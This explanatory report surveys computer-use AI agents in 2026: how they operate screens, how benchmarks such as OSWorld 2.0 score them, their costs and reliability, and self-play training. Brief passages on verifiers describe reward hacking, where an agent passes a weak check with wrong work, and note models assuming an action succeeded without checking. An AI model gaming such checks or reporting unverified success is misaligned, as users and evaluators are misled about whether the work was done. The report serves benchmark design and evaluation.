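# Can AI agents reliably use computers and browsers, and does self-play reinforcement learning help?

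## What is a computer-use agent, and what is self-play?

A computer-use agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by operating a desktop, browser or app through its interface. It receives a picture of the screen and returns clicks, keystrokes and scrolls. Most software has buttons and menus for people but no convenient way for other programs to control it, so an agent that can use those buttons and menus can in principle operate almost any software. AI companies now sell this ability as a main feature. At the September 2026 launch of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the company's president told reporters that the model could fill out forms and move through spreadsheets and web pages "often at superhuman speed" (Forlini, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, 2026).

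In self-play, a model trains by practicing with itself or a copy of itself, which can act as an opponent or set the tasks. Self-play produced a superhuman Go program in 2017, and researchers are now trying it on agents that operate software.

### The agent's loop

Suppose a user asks an agent to change the delivery address in an account at a web shop. The model receives the request together with an observation, usually a screenshot of the shop's home page. It infers that the account settings are probably behind the small icon at the top right, so it outputs a left click at x = 1180, y = 64, measured in pixels from the top-left corner. A program executes the click and sends back a new screenshot, which shows an account menu. The model then clicks "Addresses" and "Edit", replaces the old street with the new one and clicks "Save". The next screenshot shows a green banner. If the model judges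 that the job is finished, it requests no more actions and writes a closing message to the user.

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang et al., 2024), a widely used test of such agents, describes this loop as a partially observable Markov decision process. At each step, the agent observes part of the computer's state and picks an action, which leads to a new state and a new observation. The loop runs until the agent outputs DONE, outputs FAIL because it judges the task impossible, or runs out of steps.

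Because the environment is only partially observable, the agent can't tell from the green banner whether the shop also changed the address on an order placed yesterday. A careful agent would open the order page to check, but agents don't always do this. In its current developer manual, *Computer use tool*, Anthropic warns that its model Claude sometimes assumes an action worked without checking, and suggests instructing the model to take a screenshot after each step and evaluate the result.

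The program that executes the clicks is part of the harness, the software around the model that supplies screenshots and tools, executes actions and manages memory. The model has no direct connection to the computer, so the harness turns "left click at 1180, 64" into a real mouse event, often inside a virtual machine to keep mistakes from affecting anything valuable. The harness's design can change results a great deal. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar situations, GPT-6 Astra scored 66% with the standard harness and 99.9% with a richer one, according to Forlini. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test office work, but an agent's score on office tasks also depends on both the model and the harness.

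The harness also enforces a step budget, a cap on how many times the loop may run. Anthropic's sample code stops after ten rounds by default, which prevents a stuck agent from running up costs. Xie and colleagues allowed 15 steps in 2024. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a successor by XLANG Lab and collaborators, allows 500. Its median task takes a person about 1.6 hours.

With batched tool calls, a model can return several actions in one step, such as a click, some typing and a request for a screenshot. The harness runs them in order and skips the rest if one fails. On OSWorld 2.0, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged about 482 tool calls in 103 steps per task with batching, and about 190 steps when it could make only one call at a time. Fewer steps mean less waiting and fewer chances for the page to change between the screenshot and the click. But the model plans the later actions in a batch before it has seen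 the results of the earlier ones. A batch can also complete a whole purchase in one turn, so Anthropic tells developers who want a human to confirm consequential actions to make that check before every action in the batch.

### Pixels, page structure and code

Grounding means finding the exact place on the screen that an intended action refers to, such as the position of the "Save" button once the agent has decided to click it. Until October 2024, Anthropic's and OpenAI's models could not do this reliably. The software developer Simon Willison noted when Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared that earlier models could not give usable coordinates on a screenshot. Some grounding errors come from the harness. If it shrinks a screenshot before sending it to the model, it has to scale the model's coordinates back up, or the clicks land in the wrong place.

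An accessibility tree, a structured text description of the screen, makes grounding easier. It lists each element's type, name, position and size, and screen readers for blind users rely on the same information. When Xie and colleagues tested models in 2024, the best one working from screenshots alone completed 5.8% of tasks, while the best one working from the tree completed 12.24%. They also drew numbered boxes on the screenshot so that the model could name a box instead of a point. This helped less than they expected, and they suspected that crowded screens such as spreadsheets produced too many boxes. They still thought agents should eventually work from screenshots alone, because some software has no good tree and a full tree can take up tens of thousands of tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads.

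An agent confined to the browser gets more of this structure. Anthropic's *Browser use tool* lets the model read the page as a list in which every link, button and text box has a reference. In the shop, it might find a text box named "Street" with the reference 14, and can fill it without locating it in a picture. If an advertisement loads and pushes the form down, the reference still works, whereas a pixel coordinate would point at something else. The model can also read the page's text, elements below the visible part of the page and the addresses of open tabs. If the developer allows it, the model can read error messages and network traffic too. Anthropic's desktop tool supplies only screenshots and coordinates.

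However, the browser agent can't see anything outside the page, such as the file manager, other programs or the frame of the browser window. Canvas drawings, embedded video and frames from other websites also often have no useful entry in the tree, so the agent uses screenshots and coordinates for them instead.

Many agents avoid the graphical interface entirely when they can. If the task is to correct 200 addresses in a spreadsheet, a short script replaces hundreds of clicks and avoids grounding errors. Claude typically has a command line and a text editor as well as the mouse. Agents differ widely in how much they use code and how much they use the graphical interface. On OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 devoted 78% of its effort to code, files and direct calls to applications through an API (an interface made for programs). Claude Opus 4.7 split its effort evenly between such operations and the graphical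 interface, with about 37% on each. GPT-5.5 did well where an application gave programs structured access and worse where a requirement appeared only on the screen. These results come from one run per model, so they describe how the models worked but don't show which approach is better.

### Early history, 2024 to January 2025

Current agents score far higher than the early ones described here. In April 2024, Xie and colleagues published OSWorld, a set of 369 tasks on a real Linux desktop with programs such as Chrome, LibreOffice and the image editor GIMP. Each task has a script that checks the result. Computer science students completed 72.36% of the tasks, with a median time of just under two minutes. The best model, GPT-4, completed 12.24%. The students' score became the standard comparison for agents, but it is a modest standard because they had basic computer skills and had not used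 the software or seen the tasks before.

On 22 October 2024 Anthropic opened a public beta of its computer-use feature. *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (Anthropic, 2024) reported that the model scored 14.9% on OSWorld using only screenshots, and 22.0% when allowed more steps. Anthropic called the feature experimental and said the model still had trouble with scrolling and dragging. On 23 January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, an agent that used a web browser on the user's behalf. *Computer-Using Agent* (OpenAI, 2025) reported that the model behind Operator scored 38.1% on OSWorld. By mid-2026 the best agents had passed the human score on OSWorld's short tasks.

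A success rate of this kind shows what an agent can do, but not how reliably it can repeat the same task. Unusually, OpenAI's announcement included a table of repeated attempts at the same request. Operator made a shopping list in a to-do app in 10 attempts out of 10, and found a suitable house on a property site in 3 out of 10. A search for a concert hall succeeded 8 times in 10 when the prompt gave exact hours and pointed to the site's filters, and 3 times in 10 when it did not.

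In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) measured the same thing on OSWorld by running an agent based on GPT-5 ten times on each task. It succeeded at least once on about 78% of the tasks and all ten times on about 36%. Researchers write the chance of at least one success in k attempts as pass@k, and the chance that all k succeed as pass^k. Pass^k matters more to someone who has an agent do a weekly chore unsupervised.

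### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model is called a policy, meaning a rule that chooses the next action from what it has observed. One complete attempt is a rollout, and the record of its actions and observations is the trajectory. The score is the reward, usually 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the program or model that sets it is the verifier. *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026) states the standard aim, which is to find the model parameters θ that maximise E[R(x, τ)], the average reward R over tasks x and the trajectories τ that the policy produces on them.

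For the web shop, a verifier could be a script that reads the account's record in the shop's database after the rollout and compares it with the address the user asked for. It gives no credit for a sensible route through the menus. It also misses anything its author forgot to check. If it compares only the street, an agent that also deleted the phone number still gets a 1.

Such tasks take a lot of work to make, because somebody has to set up the starting state, write the request and program the check. Nine students spent about 1,800 hours making the 369 tasks of OSWorld, close to five hours each. Liu and colleagues say that AppWorld, a collection of tasks in a simulated world of everyday apps, took five months of human work, and they argue that this labour limits how far reinforcement learning for agents can grow. Self-play is attractive because it might remove that limit.

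### Two senses of self-play

In the older sense of self-play, a model plays a game against itself. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes the best-known case, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero. Its neural network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. A search procedure uses the network to look ahead and usually finds stronger moves than the network alone would choose. The program plays both sides this way. When the game ends, the rules of Go determine the score, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the network to bring its move probabilities closer to those of the search and its estimate closer to the actual result. The improved network plays the next games.

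AlphaGo Zero started from random moves. After about three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. Silver and colleagues also trained a network on human expert games, which predicted human moves better but was much worse at winning. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, credit the program's success to the rising quality of its practice, since its opponent improves each time it does.

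In the newer sense of self-play, one copy of the model sets a task and another attempts it. Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues called the two copies Alice and Bob in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play* (2017). Alice sets a task by doing it. In a small maze, she might walk to a switch, turn off the light and stop. Bob then has to undo what she did or, if the maze resets first, repeat it. Bob's reward falls with the time he takes, and Alice's rises with how much longer he takes than she did, so her best choice is the simplest task he cannot yet do. The tasks get harder as Bob improves, without anyone having to design the sequence. The researchers mixed these rounds with attempts at the real goal, reaching a flag in the maze. Bob learned to reach the flag in far fewer attempts than an agent trained on that goal alone, not counting his rounds with Alice.

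Recent work on language models calls the two roles proposer and solver, and this sense of self-play matters most for computer use. A web shop doesn't play against the agent, so there is no natural opponent. The rules of Go can score any finished game, even a new one, but shop software has no rule for deciding whether a session succeeded. The right end state depends on what the user asked for, so every new task needs a new check.

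That requirement has shaped the field. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) describes self-play for language models as a cycle of proposing, solving and evaluating, and its survey finds most of the work in areas such as mathematics and programming, where a machine can check the answer. A machine can also check whether an address was changed, once a person or program has written the check. But a proposer that has seen only the shop's front page has too little information about what the shop permits, so it may propose an impossible task. Liu and colleagues regard this as a central difference between software and the areas where self-play has worked best.

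Alice and Bob also needed an environment they could reverse or reset. Restoring a saved snapshot returns a whole virtual machine to its earlier state, but it can't undo an order that a live online shop has already shipped.

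## How much work do the best agents finish today?

As of late 2026, the best computer-use agents finish nearly nine in ten short desktop tasks, but fewer than half of the tasks that would take a person an hour or two. The figure for short tasks is fairly reliable because the benchmark's team verified it. Most figures for long tasks come from companies that sell agents and ran their tests under different conditions.

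### Short desktop tasks

OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of the 2024 OSWorld benchmark, is the usual test of agents on short tasks. Most of its tasks involve one or two applications, and an agent gets credit only if the final result passes the task's check.

Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) reproduces the results that the OSWorld team had verified by early August 2026. Intelligence-Indeed Agent, a harness that lets its model write code as well as click, leads with 90.2%. Among models without a separate channel for code, Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% and Claude Opus 5 scored 83.4%. The computer science students who set the human standard in 2024 completed about 72% of the tasks.

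Smaller and cheaper models have also outscored the students. Holo3, a specialised model from H Company, averaged 80.4% over two runs. Three Chinese models, MiniMax M3, Qwen 3.7 Plus and Kimi K2.6, scored between 73% and 75%. A year earlier, in July 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 had the best verified result for a model without extra channels, at 43.9%.

Nearly all of these results come from a single run. When teams repeated the test, their scores typically varied by a point or two, so the gap between Fable 5 and Opus 5 could be partly luck. The number of steps an agent is allowed has a larger effect. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.9% with 15 steps, 58.1% with 50 and 62.9% with 100.

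The companies' own figures for short tasks are largely accurate. R&D World (2026) collected them in June from launch materials and system cards, the documents in which developers report tests of a new model. Anthropic reported 85.0% for Fable 5, one point below the score that the OSWorld team later verified. OpenAI reported 78.7% for GPT-5.5.

### OSWorld 2.0 and its longer tasks

*OSWorld 2.0* contains 108 workflows that resemble a morning's office work more than a single command. In one, the user asks the agent to submit a travel reimbursement claim. The agent has to find the right account codes in a policy document, then fill in an old-fashioned web portal. To do this, it needs receipts from an email account, the matching charges from a bank account, and personal details that appear only in an earlier report. While the agent is working, a new email arrives that changes what it should claim.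 One piece of evidence is also inconsistent, and the agent should ask the user about it before submitting.

The median workflow takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, roughly 48 times as long as the median task in the original OSWorld. About 70% of the workflows take more than an hour. Claude Opus 4.7 needed an average of 318 tool calls per task, compared with about 30 on the older benchmark. Nearly two thirds of the tasks require at least two applications or web services. The others mostly require in-depth use of one program, such as a video editor or an engineering tool.

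A small team of trained annotators wrote about 90% of the tasks. They learned each program from tutorials and documentation, then drafted workflows based on online discussions and their own work. The researchers also tried interviews with professionals, which produced good tasks but cost too much, and questionnaires, which produced few usable ones. Tasks proposed by a language model tended to have unrealistic files, combine unrelated operations, and overlook other valid solutions, which left openings for reward hacking (earning a passing score without doing what was intended). The team ended up using the model only for ideas.

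The benchmark runs its own copies of 31 web services, including email, banking and team chat. This keeps the tests repeatable, since a real site might change its layout or block the agent halfway through a study. Using copies also removes some of the difficulty of the real web. A language model plays the user and answers the agent's questions using only the facts the benchmark's designers gave it.

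Scoring is based on the final state of the computer, so an agent can complete a task in any way. Each task has about 27 checks on average. Most are programs that inspect a file or a database record. A language model judges what a program cannot easily check, such as whether an email suits its context, and these judgements account for 11.5% of the total score.

The checks produce two scores. Strict completion is the share of tasks in which every check passes, and the partial score is the weighted share of checks that pass, averaged over tasks. Suppose an agent misses the late email and claims the wrong amount, but fills in the rest of the reimbursement form correctly. It gets most of the partial credit but no strict credit. The agent has still saved a good deal of work for a person who reviews the form before it goes out, but without a review, the employer receives a wrong claim. Strict completion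 is therefore the better guide to what an agent can do unsupervised.

### Scores from June to November 2026

In the benchmark's first results, from June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 did best, completing 20.6% of the tasks with a partial score of 54.8%. A completed task earns a full score, so Opus 4.8 passed about 43% of the checks by weight on the tasks it failed. GPT-5.5 completed 13.0% and had a partial score of 49.5%. The best models with downloadable weights completed under 5%.

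Agents did worse on longer tasks. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks that take a person under 45 minutes. No model in that comparison completed more than 10% of the tasks that take 137 to 163 minutes, and none completed any longer task. Length can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.5 completed almost 79% of the tasks in the older OSWorld-Verified. Even the shorter OSWorld 2.0 tasks must contain something that the older ones lack. The OSWorld 2.0 paper suggests that this is mostly information the agent has to find and keep track of for itself.

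Scores rose quickly over the summer. Steel.dev, a company that provides browsers for AI agents, keeps a list of published results with notes on how each test was run. The table below shows selected entries. A dash means the list gives no strict figure.

| Agent | Tester | Strict completion | Partial score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Benchmark's authors | 13.0% | 49.5% | June release, official settings |
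| Claude Opus 4.8 | Benchmark's authors | 20.6% | 54.8% | June release, official settings |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Snorkel AI | 27.3% | 62.7% | 500 steps |
| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI | 31.4% | 68.3% | 500 steps, highest effort |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | 32.0% | 66.9% | August release, Meta's harness |
| Simular Sai | Simular | 28.3% | 73.0% | Simular's own agent |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 41.7% | 77.9% | August release, modified tasks and grading |
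| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | – | 69.2% | August release, offline subset, best of three runs |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI | – | 70.5% | August release, offline subset |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | – | 72.6% | August release, offline subset |

Claude Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, has the highest scores in both columns. But Anthropic changed some tasks and some of the grading for that test, so its scores are not directly comparable with the others. Steel.dev names Muse Spark 1.3's 32.0% as the best strict result. The GPT-6 and Gemini 4 figures cover only the tasks that work without internet access.

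A higher partial score doesn't always mean more finished work. Simular Sai has a higher partial score than Claude Opus 5 but completed fewer tasks. With more thinking time, Claude Sonnet 4.6's partial score rose from 33.9% to 41.5%, while its strict completion rate fell from 9.3% to 8.3%, a difference of one task.

GPT-6 Astra's partial score of 72.6% doesn't show how many tasks it finishes. Agents with partial scores between 67% and 73% completed 28% to 32% of the tasks. If GPT-6 Astra follows the same pattern, it completes about a third, but this is only an estimate. Steel.dev's list runs to late November and doesn't include the three companies' newest models, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon.

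### Professional and business work

Two other benchmarks cover professional work but depend less on the screen. Agents' Last Exam sets economically valuable tasks and lets the agent use a command line, files, code and web access as well as a graphical interface. The OSWorld 2.0 paper reports that only 34% of the public tasks in Agents' Last Exam name graphical software as the main tool. OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported scores on Agents' Last Exam of 59.3% for Astra, 55.5% for Claude Opus 5, 53.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 48.7% for Claude Fable 5.

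This test has tiers of difficulty, and an average score can hide large differences between them. Machine Heart's *Claude Fable 5 Scores Zero on ALE’s Hardest Tier* reported that Fable 5 passed none of the hardest tasks. In the same period, it ranked first on Agent Arena, a comparison based on real users' work.

AutomationBench measures business workflows that run across several applications. It uses the integrations of Zapier, a service that connects business software, so it tests whether an agent can carry out a process more than whether it can find a button. Scores have risen very fast. In May 2026, Digital Applied (2026) reported 15.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 12.9% for GPT-5.5, and took these scores as a sign that automation across many tools remained hard. By September, OpenAI was reporting 41.4% for GPT-6 Astra and 31.4% for Claude Fable 5.1.

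In November, Anthropic published a comparison in which Gemini 4 Carbon scored 53.9% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 51.4% (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). The best score had more than tripled in under six months. Anthropic made all the measurements in the comparison itself (Vonk, 2026, *Claude Fable 5.2 is out*), but bias in its own favour is less of a worry on this test because a competitor came first. At the time, only selected organisations could use Gemini 4 Carbon.

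Vonk also notes a large rise on the Remote Labor Index, which tests agents on the kind of projects people hire freelancers for. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, against 17.9% for its predecessor from two months earlier. The index measures the quality of the finished product, not how well an agent uses a screen, but the rise suggests that the newest models are better at long work without supervision. They would therefore probably score higher on OSWorld 2.0 too.

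### Browser tasks

Tests on live websites are more realistic than tests on copies, but their results are harder to interpret. A site can change between runs or block automated visitors, so an agent may fail for reasons that have little to do with its skill.

BU Bench V1 is a set of such tasks from Browser Use, a company that maintains an open-source library for browser agents. The tasks involve searching, moving through several pages, filling in forms and extracting information from PDFs and downloaded files. Browser Use's *Claude Fable Sets High Score on BU Bench* reported that Claude Fable 5 scored 80.0% in mid-2026, 12 points above GPT-5.5. Browser Use designed the benchmark and ran the models on its own library, so the scores measure how well the models work with that library in particular.

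ClawBench, from spring 2026, is closer to the errands people might want to hand over. It has 153 everyday tasks on live websites, such as buying something, booking an appointment or applying for a job. The test harness blocks only the final submission, so that no order goes through. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed about a third of the tasks. The same model scored 72.1% on OSWorld-Verified, almost exactly the students' level, so its human-level score on short desktop tasks did not carry over to ordinary websites. The best models of late 2026 are well ahead of Sonnet 4.6 and would probably do better.

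Online-Mind2Web, an older benchmark, has 300 tasks on 136 popular websites. Google's *Introducing the Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model* reported in October 2025 that its model reached just over 70% accuracy, taking about 225 seconds per task. The browser company Browserbase ran some of Google's tests on its own harness. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Additional Information* (2025) explains that such results are sensitive to the agent's environment and instructions, which is a good reason not to rank models by scores from different harnesses. These figures are also more than a year old.

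Many company tables list BrowseComp beside these tests, but its 1,266 hard problems reward research depth and accuracy more than navigation, according to gentic.news' *Gemini 3.1 Pro*. The agent has to find and report an obscure fact, which it can do by running searches and reading text. It never has to fill in a form, change a setting or place an order, so there is no final website state to check and little the agent could break.

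The best models now score around 90% on BrowseComp. OpenAI lists 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra, 90.8% for Claude Opus 5 and 87.4% for Claude Fable 5. These scores are a poor guide to how well a model operates software. GPT-5.5 scored 84.4% on BrowseComp, according to R&D World's table, but completed only 13.0% of the workflows in OSWorld 2.0.

### Time and cost per task

The best agents may already be faster than people on long tasks, at least when they succeed. OpenAI simulated its models' running time on the offline part of OSWorld 2.0 and estimated about 40 minutes per task for GPT-6 Astra and about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. A skilled person takes a median of about 96 minutes, but that figure covers all 108 tasks, not just the offline ones, so the comparison is loose.

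Cost is less favourable. In the June tests, Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per task, Claude Opus 4.7 about $34 and GPT-5.5 about $26. These are prices per attempt. If a user throws away every failed attempt, the cost per finished task is the price divided by the completion rate:

- about $350 for Claude Opus 4.8
- about $196 for GPT-5.5
- about $185 for Claude Opus 4.7

For comparison, 1.6 hours of work at $40 an hour costs $64. The agent's true cost is higher still, because someone has to check which attempts failed.

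Simular reported that its agent cost $15.70 per task, which comes to about $56 per finished task. MiniMax M3 cost only $2.40 per attempt in the June tests, but it finished fewer than one in twenty tasks, so each finished task cost about $52. A cheap agent that fails this often is useful only if checking its work costs almost nothing.

In June, higher completion rates took many more tokens. GPT-5.5 produced about 37,000 tokens per task, and OSWorld 2.0 found that giving it more steps barely helped. Claude Opus 4.8 produced about 224,000. Near the top of the range, each additional percentage point of strict completion took another 25,000 to 30,000 tokens per task. The extra tokens did little to raise the partial score, which was already close to 50% for all the strongest models. They went mainly into finishing tasks that a model using fewer tokens would have left incomplete.

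Browser Use paid $580.87 to run Claude Fable 5 on 100 browser tasks, or about $5.80 each, and called the price exorbitant. Prices per token have since fallen, and Claude Fable 5.2 costs 20% less than Fable 5.1, but the cost of a task also depends on how many tokens the model uses.

### Can the scores be trusted?

#### Errors in the checks

A check can pass bad work or fail good work. OSWorld 2.0 gives the example of a task that asks for the shortest walking route. If the check looks only at the points along the way, an agent can pass with a driving route. A rigid check may also reject a correct document over a harmless difference in formatting. To catch both kinds of error, the OSWorld 2.0 team had two people complete every task independently and studied how several leading agents attempted it. The team then revised or removed the tasks that caused trouble.

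Any remaining errors in fail verdicts affect weak results on hard benchmarks more than strong results on easy ones, because there are more failures to correct. Suppose that 15% of a benchmark's fail verdicts were wrong. Correcting them would add about two points to a score of 85%, but 12 points to a score of 20%. Correcting any wrong pass verdicts would lower the score.

#### Tasks that barely use the screen

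In 2025, the research group Epoch AI found that an agent could do about 15% of the tasks in the original OSWorld with only a command line, and that scripts could replace much of the clicking in another 30% (*What does OSWorld tell us about AI's ability to use computers?*). Even an agent that has only a mouse and keyboard can open a terminal and type a script.

A high score on OSWorld partly measures programming skill. Users may not mind how the work gets done, but the score overstates how well an agent would manage in software that a script cannot reach, such as an old company portal with no interface for programs.

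#### Different releases and settings

OSWorld 2.0 has had two main releases, from 24 June and 8 August 2026, which differ in their tasks and grading. Steel.dev calls mixing releases the main trap in reading the scores. Several groups tested some of the same models, so their results show how much the differences matter. Claude Opus 5 had a partial score of 70.6% in Anthropic's test, 70.2% in the OSWorld 2.0 team's test on the offline subset, and 68.3% in Snorkel AI's test. GPT-5.6 Sol had 62.6% in OpenAI's first test, 62.7% in Snorkel AI's, and 65.7% in OpenAI's later test on the offline subset.

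The companies' figures differ from the outside ones by only two or three points, which suggests that company-run tests have some value. However, there is no comparable outside test for Claude Fable 5.1. Its partial score is almost 12 points higher than Claude Fable 5's, and part of the gain may come from the changes to the tasks and grading. TechSpot cautioned at the time that Anthropic's results for Fable 5.1 were not independent proof of its lead.

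The step limit can affect an agent's score far more than the choice of model. In Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026), GPT-5.5 has a partial score of 46.7% with a limit of 150 steps, while Claude Opus 4.7 has 20.3%. GPT-5.5 combines several actions in each step, and Opus 4.7 takes one at a time. With 500 steps, both score about 49%. Yutori also sells an agent, Navigator n2, which ranks just behind GPT-5.5 on this leaderboard at 150 steps.

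The choice of competitors also affects how a result looks. OpenAI calls GPT-6 Astra the world's best computer-use model, but its OSWorld 2.0 table leaves the score for Claude Fable 5.1 blank. OpenAI explains in a footnote that its Claude scores follow the official settings, not Anthropic's modified test. That is a fair reason to omit the number, but OpenAI's claim still rests on a comparison that excludes the model with the highest published score.

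### Is computer use solved?

The argument that computer use is largely solved rests on the short tasks. Agents beat the students on OSWorld-Verified by 14 to 18 points, and models from several smaller companies have also outscored the students. OpenAI comes closest to claiming that the problem is solved. It presents GPT-6 Astra in its announcement as able to handle the most demanding professional work, and says the model can do many everyday tasks faster than its user. OpenAI sells access to the model, so it has an interest in describing it this way.

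OSWorld 2.0, from XLANG Lab and collaborators, takes the opposite view. It grants that scores on short tasks make desktop use look largely solved, but argues that those tasks are too short and narrow to support that conclusion, and describes agents as far from professional-level computer use. XLANG Lab and its collaborators have an interest in this view, since a benchmark attracts attention when the best models fail it. Snorkel AI, which sells data for training and testing AI, supported the work through a grant programme (Snorkel AI, 2026). Snorkel AI and Simular, which sells an agent, also co-authored the benchmark.

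On tasks of an hour or more, the researchers' view fits the evidence better. Under strict scoring, the best agent finishes only 32.0% of unmodified tasks, and even on the modified test the best result is less than half. On tasks of a few minutes, the optimistic view is nearly right for a single attempt, but an agent with a good average can still fail at a task it completed before.

The researchers based their verdict on the models of June 2026, so it is already partly out of date. When a member of the team presented the benchmark in early September, the best result in the paper was still 20.6%, but Anthropic had just reported about twice that for Claude Fable 5.1. Even without the modified test, the best strict score rose by more than half between June and November. At that pace, claims about what agents cannot finish may need revising within months.

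## Does an agent that succeeds once succeed every time?

No, even on short desktop tasks, a good agent sometimes fails at a task it has already completed. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues ran a GPT-5 agent ten times on each OSWorld task, it succeeded on some runs and failed on others for about 42% of the tasks. An average score doesn't measure this consistency, because two models with nearly the same average can differ widely in how often they repeat a success.

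### How researchers measure repeated success

As the number of attempts k grows, pass@k (at least one success) rises and pass^k (success every time) falls.

To estimate them, researchers run each task n times and count the successes, c. The estimate of pass^k for one task is

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k runs out of n. This is the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. The benchmark's pass^k is the average over its tasks. For pass@k the formula is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), which subtracts the groups in which every run failed.

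Suppose an agent attempts four tasks five times each, and k is 3. For each task, there are C(5, 3) = 10 ways to pick three of the five runs.

| Task | Successes in 5 runs | Single-run success | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 4 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| C | 2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.55 | 0.725 | 0.35 |

In task B, the four successful runs form C(4, 3) = 4 of the ten possible groups of three, so pass^3 is 4/10. In task C, the three failed runs form only one group, so the other nine groups each contain at least one success.

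If this agent had a 55% chance of success on every task, it would succeed three times in a row about 17% of the time (0.55³). Its actual pass^3 is 35%, because most of its successes come from tasks it always or nearly always completes.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 follows the same pattern on OSWorld. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues found that it succeeded in 70.2% of single runs, and in all three runs on 61.2% of the tasks. If it had the same chance of success on every task, it would have succeeded in all three runs on only 34.6% of them (0.702³), so its failures cluster in certain tasks. When Sonnet 4.6 succeeds at a task once, it has about an 87% chance (61.2/70.2) of succeeding on two further runs as well. The same calculation gives 79% for GPT-5 and 70% for Kimi K2.5.

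Because failures cluster in certain tasks, it is worth testing an agent several times on a task before relying on it. If the agent succeeds five times in a row, it can probably do that task consistently. A single success is weaker evidence, since the agent might complete the task only half the time.

### Randomness and changes to the screen

A language model normally picks each token partly at random, which may explain why an agent can succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues removed this randomness from three small open models and ran each OSWorld task three times. Pass^3, the share of tasks solved in all three runs, rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS-1.5, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for Qwen3-VL-8B. Making the models follow the same written plan on every run didn't help consistently either.

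Even without random choices, all three models failed to repeat some of their successes. OpenCUA succeeded in 25.9% of individual runs, but it succeeded in all three runs on only 18.0% of tasks. One reason is that the computer's state varies between runs. *GUI-HARVEST* (2026), a study of how to improve harnesses automatically, found that freshly reset machines differ in their clocks, notifications and cursor animation. Pages also load at different speeds. Each screenshot influences the model's next action, so a small early difference can lead to larger ones. In one example, two runs shared their first four steps, diverged at the fifth and received opposite scores.

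Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also varied the desktop's wallpaper, cursor size, icons, time zone and dock position, none of which affected what counted as a correct result. They compared three runs on one desktop with three runs on desktops that looked different. Claude Sonnet 4.6's pass^3 fell from 61.2% to 55.7%. GPT-5's fell from 45.4% to 41.6%, which could be chance, and Kimi K2.5's barely changed.

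The losses are modest, but they suggest that benchmarks slightly overstate how well agents perform. A test restores the same desktop before each run, while a real user's screen changes from day to day.

### Ambiguous instructions

Unclear requests had a larger effect. In one OSWorld task, the user asks the agent to make Times New Roman the default font. GPT-5 changed the default in the open document, but the benchmark's check required a change to the default for all documents. In another task, the user asks for a "note" on a slide. Kimi K2.5 added a comment, but the check required speaker notes. Both readings of each request are reasonable, and an agent may choose a different one from one run to the next.

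The researchers tried several remedies. First, they had a language model rewrite each instruction to mention whatever the check required, without giving step-by-step directions. People corrected 25 of the 361 rewrites, mostly because the new version made the task impossible.

In a separate test, the agent received the original instruction and up to five retries. In one version, the agent learned only that it had failed. In the other, a model playing the user explained what was wrong.

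Finally, they used the clarified instructions again and had a model compare successful and failed runs of the same task. The model wrote a plan for the next set of runs, then refined it based on the results. The table shows pass^3 for each remedy.

| Setting | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 45.4% | 61.2% | 35.7% |
| Clarified instruction | 57.6% | 67.3% | 38.2% |
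| Retries, told only of the failure | 55.7% | 66.8% | 49.6% |
| Retries with an explanation | 63.2% | 70.6% | 63.4% |
| Clarified instruction plus a plan | 61.8% | 63.2% | 43.5% |
| Clarified instruction plus a refined plan | 65.1% | 66.2% | 42.4% |

Explanations after a failure helped all three models, Kimi K2.5 most of all. Plans helped GPT-5 and Kimi but made Claude less reliable than the clarified instruction alone. The researchers suspect this is because Claude often works through code. Code can change files without changing the screen, so the model writing the plan may have missed part of what Claude did.

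All of these remedies relied on the benchmark's evaluator, which a real user doesn't have. The model that rewrote the instructions could read the checking script. A failed check triggered each retry, and the simulated user had access to the check's requirements. The planning model received correct labels showing which runs had succeeded.

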